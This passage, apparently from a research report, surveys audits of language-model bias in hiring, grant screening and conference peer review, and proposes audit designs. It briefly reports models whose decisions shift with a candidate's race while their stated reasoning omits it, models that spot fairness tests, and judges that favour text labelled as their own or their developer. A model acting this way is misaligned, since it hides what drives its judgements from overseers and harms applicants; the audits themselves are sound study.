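Xu and colleagues varied who wrote the summary of the same candidate, whereas most researchers who audit hiring models vary who the candidate appears to be while keeping the career the same. These more common audits cover ordinary jobs and mostly legally protected groups, but they provide the best measurements of how large a screening model's biases are and of what happens when a person makes the final decision.

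### Matched applications and the four-fifths rule

Economists invented the correspondence experiment to test employers, typically by changing only the name on made-up applications and counting the replies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to models, using 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and four made-up candidates for each. Every candidate applied twice, once under a distinctively White name and once under a distinctively Black one. The model read one application at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

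Only the pairs with two different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the White name and rejected the Black one in 953 of its 24,024 pairs, and did the reverse in 443. The gap in favour of White names is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

An earlier experiment on 108 large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points. Only the name differed within each pair, so the name must have caused the gap, although a name can suggest class and education as well as race.

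Auditors often use the four-fifths rule, from guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, to judge whether a gap in selection rates is large enough to worry about. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and treat a result below 80% as a sign of adverse impact. Kaya and Bogers (2026) caution in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that this is only a rule of thumb.

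The judge from the earlier example marks one group down by 0.2 standard deviations. When the top 10% of applicants get through, they include 117 of every 1,000 favoured applicants and 83 of every 1,000 others. The ratio is 83/117, or 71%, so the judge fails. When the top half get through, the ratio is 460/540, or 85%, so the judge passes despite having the same bias.

The rule can also fail a fair selection process when few people are selected. If a programme filled 20 places by lottery from two large groups of equal size, it would fail the rule about half the time, because a 12 to 8 split is enough to fail. Even with 126 offers, the number in the MATS round, a fair lottery would fail about 18% of the time.

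### Race and gender

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn documents into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. They ran 27 statistical tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. These percentages don't show how many applicants lost out or by how much.

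The direction of the racial bias also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in ordinary text as the Black names, to mirror the American population. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

Later audits used models that read an application and answer in words. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (An, Huang and colleagues, VoxDev, 2025) describes a test in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked seven models whom to interview, first with a bare prompt and then with details of a real employer. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries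 for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions varying the applicant's gender and ethnic group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine.

| Audit | Model's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to a phone interview | GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. The later models showed no gap, or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points and women by up to 5.80 |
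| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | Score from 0 to 100 | GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women 0.45 higher than men, and Black men 0.30 lower than White men |
| Karvonen and Marks | Yes or no to an interview | Gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men, with no consistent pattern by race |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rating, yes or no, and ranking | None of 36 planned comparisons significant after correction for their number |

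Most of these gaps are small, and many would satisfy the four-fifths rule. In An and colleagues' audit, about 35% of applicants would pass if employers advanced everyone who scored at least 80. GPT-3.5 Turbo's biases would raise Black women's chances by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4, so Black men would pass at roughly 92% of the rate for Black women.

Overcorrection by developers may explain why the audits found bias in different directions. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suspect this comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to remove bias. Successive OpenAI models fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap.

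### Why the audits disagree

The age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different results in three of these audits. It favoured men when it chose whom to call, women when it gave scores, and men again when it estimated salaries. The researchers may have used different releases of the model, but they also gave it different tasks.

They also signalled gender differently. Keita and colleagues gave the male versions words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", as real references often do. In the cases where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for only a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a much larger test by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts,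 in which both the size and the direction of bias changed with the cue used to signal a group.

The gaps also depend on the rest of the prompt. When Karvonen and Marks used a bare prompt, a request to avoid discrimination kept the gaps close to zero. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points despite the same request. Asking for reasons before the decision removed this gap, but telling the model to accept only the top 10% brought it back. The MATS fellowship made offers to one applicant in 17, which is closer to the top-10% condition than to the bare prompt.

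Vohra and Ravikiran found that the form of an audit can hide a bias or create one. When they showed models the same résumé under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness in 89% of cases. But they also gave equal ranks when the four copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race, or that they behaved well because they recognised a test. In rankings of candidates who really differed, the effect of being in the first position on the list was about twice the largest demographic effect, though the data were too noisy to establish that the position effect was larger.

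One of their side experiments seemed to show a large penalty for Black names under reworded instructions, but the penalty disappeared once they noticed that the two groups had received different applications. The main result is also limited, because all the hiring tests used just 12 base résumés.

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten audit tools on ten leading models and found that the tools generally disagreed about which models were most biased. An institution therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a fair screening model. It would have to test the model with its own instructions, rubric and cutoff.

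### Disability, age and education

The evidence on disability is more consistent. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave five small models three candidates for each of 16 occupations. The candidates were identical except that one reported a disability, one reported none and one declined to answer. Over about 102,000 choices, all five models picked the candidate without a disability most often, sometimes with the stated reason that this person would need no accommodations. Because the models had to choose among equally qualified candidates, the test shows a preference but doesn't measure how much better qualified a disabled candidate would have to be to overcome it. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, tested six models on 2,820 hiring scenarios and found that some harms, such as tokenism, rose sharply when a disabled candidate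 was also marginalised by gender or caste.

Results on age are weaker. Two of the audit tools in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* forced models to choose between a younger and an older candidate, and they gave opposite results. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) found a different kind of bias in résumés written by GPT, every one of which described a recent university graduate.

Education is harder to audit, because an employer may have good reason to care about it. Karvonen and Marks used it as a hidden sign of race by adding a line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured graduates of two historically Black colleges over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. Neutralising the models' internal representation of race, which the researchers had located using unrelated texts, removed most of the gap. The models were evidently inferring race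 from the college, so deleting names would not have prevented the bias.

### Whether people correct the model

MATS and Purdue both left the final choice to people. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington-led study, tested whether people in that position notice biased advice. The researchers recruited people in the United States online, gave them four minutes to choose three of five men for a job, and analysed the choices of 528 participants. Two of the men were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. The researchers scripted the advice and presented it as coming from an AI system.

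They discarded rounds in which someone chose the unsuitable man, so each remaining decision came down to which of the four good candidates to leave out. For well-paid jobs, the estimated chance that a participant chose both White candidates and only one of the others was:

| Advice | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Even-handed | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 75% |
| Strongly in favour of White candidates | 90% |
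| Moderately in favour of the others | 25% |
| Strongly in favour of the others | 9% |

The moderate advice favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants followed it almost exactly. The 90% figure corresponds to selection rates of about 95% for White candidates and 55% for the others, a ratio of 58%. The ratio was 99% without advice and 71% with the moderate advice, which still falls below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

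People with hiring experience did no better. Participants who rated the advice as poor still moved towards it, by about 45 percentage points in one condition. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to shift choices by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

Because the four men were equally good, the experiment shows that people follow a biased model's advice when choosing between equals, but not that they would accept a clearly worse candidate. Choosing between equals is still the relevant case for a programme with many applicants near its cutoff. The researchers also had to drop more than a fifth of the otherwise usable rounds because of an error in the advice, leaving 1,526. The study has no known direct replication, and the earlier experiments that Wilson and colleagues cite disagree on whether people amplify a model's bias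 or reduce it.

Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result in real recruitment, where recruiters' selections were closer to gender parity than a matching program's top suggestions. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters look for candidates to contact about each vacancy. Since 2023, the program has first shown them a list of 100 suggestions, which they may ignore. Across 58,765 vacancies, women's chance of selection divided by men's was 0.70 for the program's top suggestions, 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the list and 0.85 for recruiters who used it and then searched for themselves.

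Recruiters partly corrected the list, with a ratio of 0.79 among the suggested people they contacted and a better one, 0.88, among the people they found afterwards. Recruiters decided vacancy by vacancy whether to use the list, so the comparison isn't randomised, and the jobs for which they skipped it may have been of a different kind. The ratio also counts every CV in the database, whether or not its owner suited the vacancy.

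Unlike Wilson's participants, the Danish recruiters could search a database of 180,000 CVs for people the program had left out. A mentor or coordinator who sees only the applicants a model has passed can't do this. The Danish result is therefore a poor guide to programmes where a model filters applicants, though a better one to programmes where it only advises.

Better models may also make people less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI adviser, a pattern called "falling asleep at the wheel".

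Even an alert reviewer would struggle to see a gap of a few points, because no single decision looks wrong. The model's stated reasons may not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checking single outputs as they appear from monitoring a system's results in bulk. A bias of this size would show up only in bulk monitoring, and only if someone had recorded the trait in question.

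### Candidates for oversight jobs

None of these audits tested candidates for jobs in AI safety, auditing or regulation. Keita and colleagues compare their work with nine earlier studies, which varied applicants' names, gender, nationality, disability and background activities. Karvonen and Marks mention a 2023 study that found bias by political affiliation, which is the closest to a test of opinions. The demographic audits did not test the effect of an applicant's views on AI, the tool used to write the application or any past work for the model's developer.

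A programme could therefore pass every demographic audit and still select heavily on applicants' views about AI. In the MATS round, mentors shortlisted the applicants who agreed least with the programme's ordering of AI risks at a quarter of the rate of those who agreed most. That is far below the four-fifths threshold, but views on AI are not among the protected traits that Wilson and Caliskan list for the United States, and MATS wanted to select on them. Models may also be biased on such questions. *BiasLab* (2026) found that the models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, which comparing names would not have revealed.

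The smallest useful experiment would vary only the applicant's opinion. Researchers would take real or realistic applications to a safety fellowship and add a paragraph to each. In one version, the applicant would argue that companies should stop training more powerful models until they can control them, and in the other, that companies should continue and test carefully. The paragraphs should be equally long, and people from the field should confirm that they are equally well argued. Two further versions, differing only in something irrelevant such as a preferred city, would show how much scores change after any small edit.

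The number of applications needed depends on the smallest gap worth finding, δ, and on the spread, s, of the differences between the two versions' scores. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level:

number of applications ≈ 7.85 × (s/δ)²

If δ is 0.2 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, and s is 0.5, an audit needs about 50 sets. If s is 1, it needs about 200. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a collection of matched test cases, recommends 36 sets with three repeats each, but for detecting effects of 0.5 standard deviations or more.

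Grading fifty applications in four versions, three times each, makes 600 gradings, which would cost about $12.50 per model at the price Purdue paid. The model should grade each version in a new conversation, using the programme's real instructions and cutoff, so that the audit resembles ordinary work. The researchers should also subtract a known penalty from a copy of the scores to check that their analysis can detect it. The grade for research skill matters most, because a gap there would mean that the applicant's opinion had affected a judgement it should not affect, whereas a gap in the grade for outlook may reflect the programme's policy.

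The same design could test whether models favour people who have worked for their developer, with past jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI in place of the opinions. A Claude model and a GPT model would both grade every version of the résumé. If both preferred the former Anthropic employee, that might only reflect a shared assessment that Anthropic provides better training. It would be a sign of favouritism if Claude preferred that candidate by a larger margin than GPT did.

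Comparing the model with human reviewers would take the most work. A person who has read one version of an application will recognise the other, so each reading needs a new application or a new reader. Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations would then take nearly 800 readings, or about 130 hours at ten minutes each. Without human readings, the experiment could show that a model penalises an opinion, but not whether the people it replaces would have penalised it more.

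## Language models in decisions on research grants

Grants can determine whether a whole team forms, and even a small grant can start a career in AI oversight. According to *regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, one early recipient of a grant through Manifund, an online platform for funding AI safety projects, now leads work on model transparency at the AI Security Institute. Another grant, for $190,000, funded a project in which a PhD student and an undergraduate produced a standard test for research on removing hazardous knowledge from models. Manifund has also built a tool that uses a language model to evaluate proposals for such grants.

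### Manival

*Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) describes the tool, Manival, after Nottingham and two colleagues had worked on it for a couple of weeks. A funder first lists the qualities that matter, such as the project leaders' expertise or the strength of their case that the work will do good. For each quality, Perplexity's Sonar, a search model, looks for evidence on the web and returns a score with its reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus then reads these results and gives an overall evaluation from 0 to 10.

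MATS used a fixed formula to combine the model's grades, so anyone who had the formula could work out the effect of each weight. Nottingham describes no such formula for Manival. If Claude decides how much each score counts, a bias could enter when it combines the scores without showing in any individual score.

Funders can write their own criteria or have a model draft them. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, cared most about the quality of the team, while Nottingham wanted to count what the team would otherwise do with its time. They also made a version that imitated the judgement of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Nottingham warned that such simulated scores might differ from the real person's views.

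Nottingham called Manival "pretty janky" and expected it to be useful mainly for flagging projects that a person should look into, not as something to defer to. A reader tried it on a familiar applicant, who scored badly because Manival found no information about the team's background, although plenty was available.

Some planned uses went beyond flagging. One was to rank the proposals in a category and move the most underrated to the top of a donor's feed, so projects further down would lose attention without anyone having rejected them. Chen also suggested that a funder could use Manival to look for signs that a large funder had supported a project and then declined to continue. This could warn a donor about a real problem, but it would also make funders' mistakes less independent, because one wrong rejection would lower the project's score with other funders.

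There is no documented case of Manival changing a grant. Nottingham names none, and Manifund does not mention the tool in its own profile in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. According to the profile, "regrantors", people who give away money on donors' behalf, make their own decisions. A regrantor or donor who consulted Manival privately would leave no public trace.

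People made the decisions in a related $1 million round in the summer of 2026. The round ran on grantmaking.ai, a new platform that Chen advises, and Manifund paid out the money. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* names three reviewers: Gavin Leech, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd. Kidd is also the chief executive of MATS, so he had a say in both a major fellowship and this round. Of 581 applications, 33 received money and 143 were screened out. Manifund's totals don't show whether software did any of that screening. The platform's developers hope to have AI sort applications in future, according to *We’re building grantmaking.ai*.

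A much smaller funder has already let a model decide. *I did my first ever grant last month* (2026) describes how its writer asked Google's Gemini to choose who would receive about $5,700 in credits for language models. The writer thought this less biased than choosing personally, but felt it was unfair not to have read every application. Each applicant had selected the provider whose credits they wanted and written two or three sentences, so Gemini's input probably showed which company's models each applicant preferred. Nothing suggests that this affected its choices, but nobody could have noticed if it had, because there was no human assessment to compare them with.

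### A few funders provide most of the money

Manifund's bulletin gives these figures for grants on AI safety. Many are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No |
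| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Seven others | About $32M | $138M | Five of the seven |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed total in 2025 and expects to supply 54% in 2026. Its funding is growing, and its share is falling only because other funders are growing faster. The table lists the funders separately, but some share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and also donates to Lightcone Commons, one of the seven smaller funders.

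Suppose a biased screening tool cut a funder's spending on one kind of project by a fifth. If only Coefficient used it, and each funder would otherwise have given such projects the same share of its budget, their total funding would fall by about 11% (0.54 × 20%). If only Manifund used it, their funding would fall by less than 0.1%. Rejected teams could apply elsewhere, but not always for the same amount. Manifund's largest grant this year has been $500,000, while Coefficient's largest was $160 million.

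However, a model can only screen applications that arrive, and Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. The six funders that take general applications expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient also runs open calls on particular subjects, so the share open to screening is somewhat higher, but most of the money depends on whom grantmakers already know or seek out. At a funder like that, a model would have more influence by helping staff with their research than by sorting proposals.

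Large funders have good reason to want such help. Coefficient Giving has 43 grantmaking staff on teams that focus on AI, or one for every $23 million it expects to give. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of this work calls staff time the main limit on its impact. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and Coefficient approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. The post does not mention using models to assess proposals. But if an investigator relied on a model's research, there would usually be only one other person to catch its errors.

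Coefficient Giving already uses an automatic filter for Project Tailwind, its search for founders of new AI safety organisations. The search opened in September 2026 with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, which does not identify the software, the filter removes submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear AI-generated. *Project Tailwind* compares the institutions Coefficient wants with aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors, so the filter affects who gets to build new oversight bodies.

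Both tests could exclude a good founder. Someone who wants to audit companies' everyday conduct might fail one by not mentioning catastrophe. The other relies on a detector, which can mistake human writing for a model's and might also reject a founder who used AI only to correct their English. The detector would counteract a judge's preference for model-like prose, but the two errors would not cancel out, because they could affect different people.

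### Identical proposals with different labels

A funder that asked a model to grade research proposals would need to know what information affects the grades. The experiment by Chae and colleagues on lists of story ideas had a second part that used research proposals. Ten models each wrote three proposals on each of three topics, 90 in all. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, then rewrote them in a uniform style to remove differences in wording that might reveal the writer.

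The ten models first scored every proposal from 1 to 10 with no author named. The researchers then made 85 pairs, each matching a proposal by the judge with one by another model that the judge had given an overall score within half a point. The judge scored each proposal in a pair again, three times with a label attributing it to the judge and three times with a label attributing it to another language model, so one of the two labels was always false.

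The table shows how much each score rose or fell, in points, because of the label and because of who had really written the proposal:

| Quality scored | Judge told it was the author | Judge really was the author |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Novelty | +0.24 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | +0.21 | +0.02 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Feasibility | −0.12 | +0.13 |

The label had a statistically significant effect on every score except expected effectiveness, while real authorship had no significant effect on any score. The rise of 0.20 in the overall score is equivalent to the judge adding one point in every fifth grading. It is smaller than the effect on story ideas, which was 0.43 points on a shorter, seven-point scale.

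The lack of an effect from real authorship is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers paired proposals that the judge already scored about equally. This matching would have removed much of any preference the judge had for its own work. The researchers used the comparison mainly to check that the matching had worked. The authorship estimate is also less precise than the label estimate, because it compares different proposals rather than the same proposal under two labels. For feasibility, the authorship estimate was slightly larger than the label estimate, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

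A funder would not normally tell a model that it had written an application, but an applicant might disclose that they drafted their proposal with Claude when Claude is the judge. False labels worked about as well as true ones, so an applicant could also make this claim falsely. But a proposal drafted with a model's help is not quite the model's "own", and nobody in this experiment described a proposal as written by a person. The experiment therefore can't show whether a judge would favour AI-assisted proposals over those by people working alone.

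The scores might also depend on which model judges the proposals. With the story ideas, Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own and left the others almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 instead lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's. If the models treated proposals the same way, an applicant who disclosed help from a rival company's model would lose points under GPT-5.5 but not under Claude.

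### Checking eligibility and judging merit

Trials at funders outside AI safety have tested language models on questions with a right answer, such as whether a budget is missing, and on questions that usually lack one, such as whether a project deserves money.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), funds new ideas in medical teaching through a small internal programme, which used a language model to check submissions for things like word count and a timeline. UCSF's *Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* (2026) reports that the model agreed with people on 23 of 27 proposals (85%). The four disagreements were over fairly mechanical questions, and UCSF does not say who was right. If the programme had let the model reject proposals on these grounds, a person would have needed to check them.

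MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures, reached a similar view of where models are useful. Wagh and Hanna report in *The Future of Grant-Making* that GPT-4 was most reliable at assessing basic eligibility and fit with the funder's priorities. They suggest that AI assess these and people judge qualities such as a project's likely impact. Using the model made reviewers' decisions more consistent but did not much reduce the time they spent on each application.

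Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social science research, tested language models on judging the merit of proposals. In its first round, general reviewers normally cut more than 70 short proposals a year to about 15. The organisation's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a set of AI agents that reviewed the relevant literature and analysed each proposal. Another agent then compared proposals two at a time, in more than a thousand matches, and the results were turned into a ranking with the Elo system used in chess. Under this system, a proposal gains more points for beating a highly rated rival than a weak one. Repeated matches reduce the effect of random errors, but they don't remove a preference that the agent shows in every match.

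The exercise took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. On more than 200 past applications, the model was as good as the general reviewers at identifying the proposals that Stanford Impact Labs eventually funded. This benchmark favours the human reviewers, because proposals they left off the shortlist had little chance of being funded. The model may also have had an advantage, because its agents could have found results that existed only because of the grant when they reviewed the literature on an old proposal. Stanford Impact Labs does not say whether it prevented this.

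The model also shortlisted somewhat different projects, which may have affected some fields or methods more than others. Stanford Impact Labs says it can't easily tell whether the differences reflect bias or better judgement. An AI safety funder would have the same difficulty if a model ranked, say, interpretability research above work on regulation.

The strongest evidence on how reviewers use a model's advice comes from a field experiment at MIT Solve. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a competition on health equity. Each person worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no help, GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation, or that recommendation with written reasons.

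People who had the model's advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the model recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion, people followed it equally often whether or not it gave reasons. On subjective criteria, where reviewers were least able to check the reasons, they followed the model 12 percentage points more often when it gave them.

Lane and colleagues found these effects in both experts and non-experts, whereas Wagh and Hanna report that experienced reviewers used the advice more selectively. The difference may be partly due to who counted as an expert. In Lane and colleagues' experiment, experts were people connected to MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers, whether or not they knew much about health.

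Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions from the experiment and found that people made better decisions with the model than without it. The model's written reasons made people more likely to follow its recommendations but no more accurate, and may have led them to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version of the research found that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. With reasons, reviewers rejected substantially more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

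This could matter more in AI safety than in many fields, because some of its funders deliberately seek unusual work. Leech, for instance, invited applicants to the grantmaking.ai round to send "weird maybe-cool ideas". If a screening model produced a fluent explanation of why each of these would fail, a less experienced reviewer might believe it.

### Steering a panel with a summary

A model can also influence a panel without scoring anything or recommending a decision. If members read its summary of a proposal before they form a view, the summary affects which strengths and weaknesses they think about. Even if every sentence is true, the summary could leave out the project's best result, put the main weakness first, or describe a disputed assumption as a settled fact.

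At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small AI safety funder, one person assesses each application in writing and scores it from −5 to +5, according to *Our grantmaking process*. The other fund managers then read the application and the assessment before giving their own scores. The fund approves a grant if the average score passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3. The description doesn't mention language models, but the first person could easily use one to draft the assessment that the others read before scoring.

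Suppose five managers would each have given a project a 3, and the threshold is 2.75. If the draft leaves out a strength and each manager's score drops by 0.3 as a result, the average falls to 2.7 and the project loses its grant, though the record would show that all five managers agreed.

More reviewers would not solve the problem. If each of n reviewers makes an independent error of typical size s, and a summary gives them all a common error of typical size c, the typical error in their average score is

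√(c² + s²/n)

With s = 1 and c = 0.5, the error is about 1.1 for one reviewer, 0.7 for four and 0.56 for sixteen. It never falls below 0.5, however many reviewers there are.

In its 2025–26 round, Stanford Impact Labs had people assess the proposals as usual, then showed the model's reports to key decision makers before they settled the shortlist. The reports included points that human reviewers had missed, and they influenced decisions on marginal proposals. They also helped staff find subject experts for the next round of review, so the model had some influence over who judged the proposals as well as what those judges read. Asking people for their own assessments first is sensible because it leaves a record of what they thought before they saw the reports.

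UCSF uses a model to summarise what its three reviewers wrote about each proposal. Applicants receive the feedback, so a slanted summary might mislead them about what to change, even if it did not affect who got funding. Programme leaders check the summaries, and UCSF planned to log their edits, especially for missing information and misread comments. The leaders can find omissions only by reading the original reviews, which is part of the work the summary was meant to save.

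The effect of a summary alone on a panel's decisions can so far only be inferred. In the MIT Solve experiment, the written reasons always came with a recommendation. Another experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), also added model-written explanations to an AI's predictions. Compared with seeing the predictions alone, people relied on them somewhat more, but their decisions were about as accurate. A funder could measure the effect of a summary by giving half of a panel the model's summary and the other half the full proposal, then comparing their scores.

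### Proposals that criticise the model's developer

None of these trials included a proposal to investigate the company that made the model acting as judge. This gap matters for a tool like Manival, where Claude gives the final evaluation, because a team might ask for money to check Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic has reported that its models tend to view Anthropic more favorably than they view its rivals.

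Some funders try to avoid financial conflicts of this kind. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it will give away any stake it acquires in AI companies, so that its policy grants stay independent of how those companies perform. Neither measure would cover a funder that owned no shares in an AI company but used that company's model to rank proposals. The OpenAI Foundation would have a conflict even if it used no model, since it owns a large stake in OpenAI and an OpenAI co-founder runs its work on AI resilience.

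Researchers could adapt the test of whether models favour their developer's former staff. They would write a proposal to audit Anthropic's safety claims, change only the company's name and the matching details to make one about OpenAI, and have Claude and a GPT model score both. The measure of favouritism would be

(Claude's score for auditing OpenAI − Claude's score for auditing Anthropic) − (the same difference in GPT's scores)

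If Claude gave 7.2 to the audit of OpenAI and 6.8 to the audit of Anthropic, while GPT gave both 7.0, the result would be 0.4 points. A positive result could come from either model favouring its own developer, so a judge from a third company would help show which one did.

The researchers should also compare critical and friendly proposals about the same company. A model might score both audits equally but still prefer a project that helps a developer improve its safety methods to one that checks whether those methods work. Human grantmakers may have the same preference, and some may have friends at the company, so the test would have to include their scores too.

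## Language models in peer review at machine learning conferences

Applicants for research jobs and grants usually list their publications, and in machine learning a conference paper often counts for at least as much as a journal article. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that peer review influences researchers' careers, funding and later opportunities. Publications also count in selection for MATS, an AI safety fellowship, though it is unclear how much a single acceptance helps. Conference reviewers already use language models widely, so conferences offer far more evidence than grants do on how models affect real decisions.

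### From reviews to a decision

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has a typical review process. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to read, and an algorithm assigns each paper to three or more reviewers. The reviewers score it from 1 to 10, where 5 means slightly below the standard for acceptance and 6 means slightly above. The authors reply, and reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and writes a metareview that recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs and program chairs compare these recommendations and make the final decisions.

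A model can affect whether a paper is accepted by helping a reviewer or the area chair. Several reviewers read each paper, so the others can outvote one bad review. Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) point out in *The AI Review Lottery* that there is no second metareview to offset a bad one.

Reviewers are under strong pressure to use language models. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and many ICML reviewers who broke the rules by using a model blamed their workload.

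### How often human committees disagree

Peer review was inconsistent before reviewers had language models. In 2021 the NeurIPS conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. One committee would have rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted.

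These two figures are consistent because each committee accepted only about 23% of the papers. If both had chosen that many at random, they would have disagreed on 35% of the papers, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees agreed more often than that, but luck still played a large part.

This randomness is much larger than any effect of AI in the studies that follow, but it tends to even out for a researcher who submits many papers. A bias against that researcher's kind of work would lower the chances of every paper, which could change who builds up a strong record.

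### AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024

Latona and colleagues ran all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 through GPTZero, a program that detects model-written text. They estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews, after subtracting the share of reviews from before ChatGPT that GPTZero wrongly flagged. Nearly half of all submissions had at least one flagged review.

Among reviews of the same paper, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19). When an AI-assisted and a human review gave different scores, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

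To measure the effect on acceptance, the researchers paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews and the same human scores, except that the second paper had another human review in place of the AI-assisted one. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 percentage points.

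Reviewers chose whether to use a model, so these figures may partly reflect the kind of reviewer who uses one. A hurried or inexperienced reviewer might give generous scores with or without AI.

Even if the models caused the whole effect, it would not by itself favour any group of researchers. Authors can't choose a reviewer who uses AI, so papers would gain the few extra points by chance. The makeup of the field would change only if AI-assisted reviews raised scores more for some kinds of paper than for others.

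### Do AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers?

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) tested one such possibility on more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They compared each text's vocabulary with that of human writing and of output from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to estimate how much of the text a model had written, and called it AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. This method flagged 15.5% of ICLR 2024 reviews, almost the same share as GPTZero, though the two may not have flagged the same reviews.

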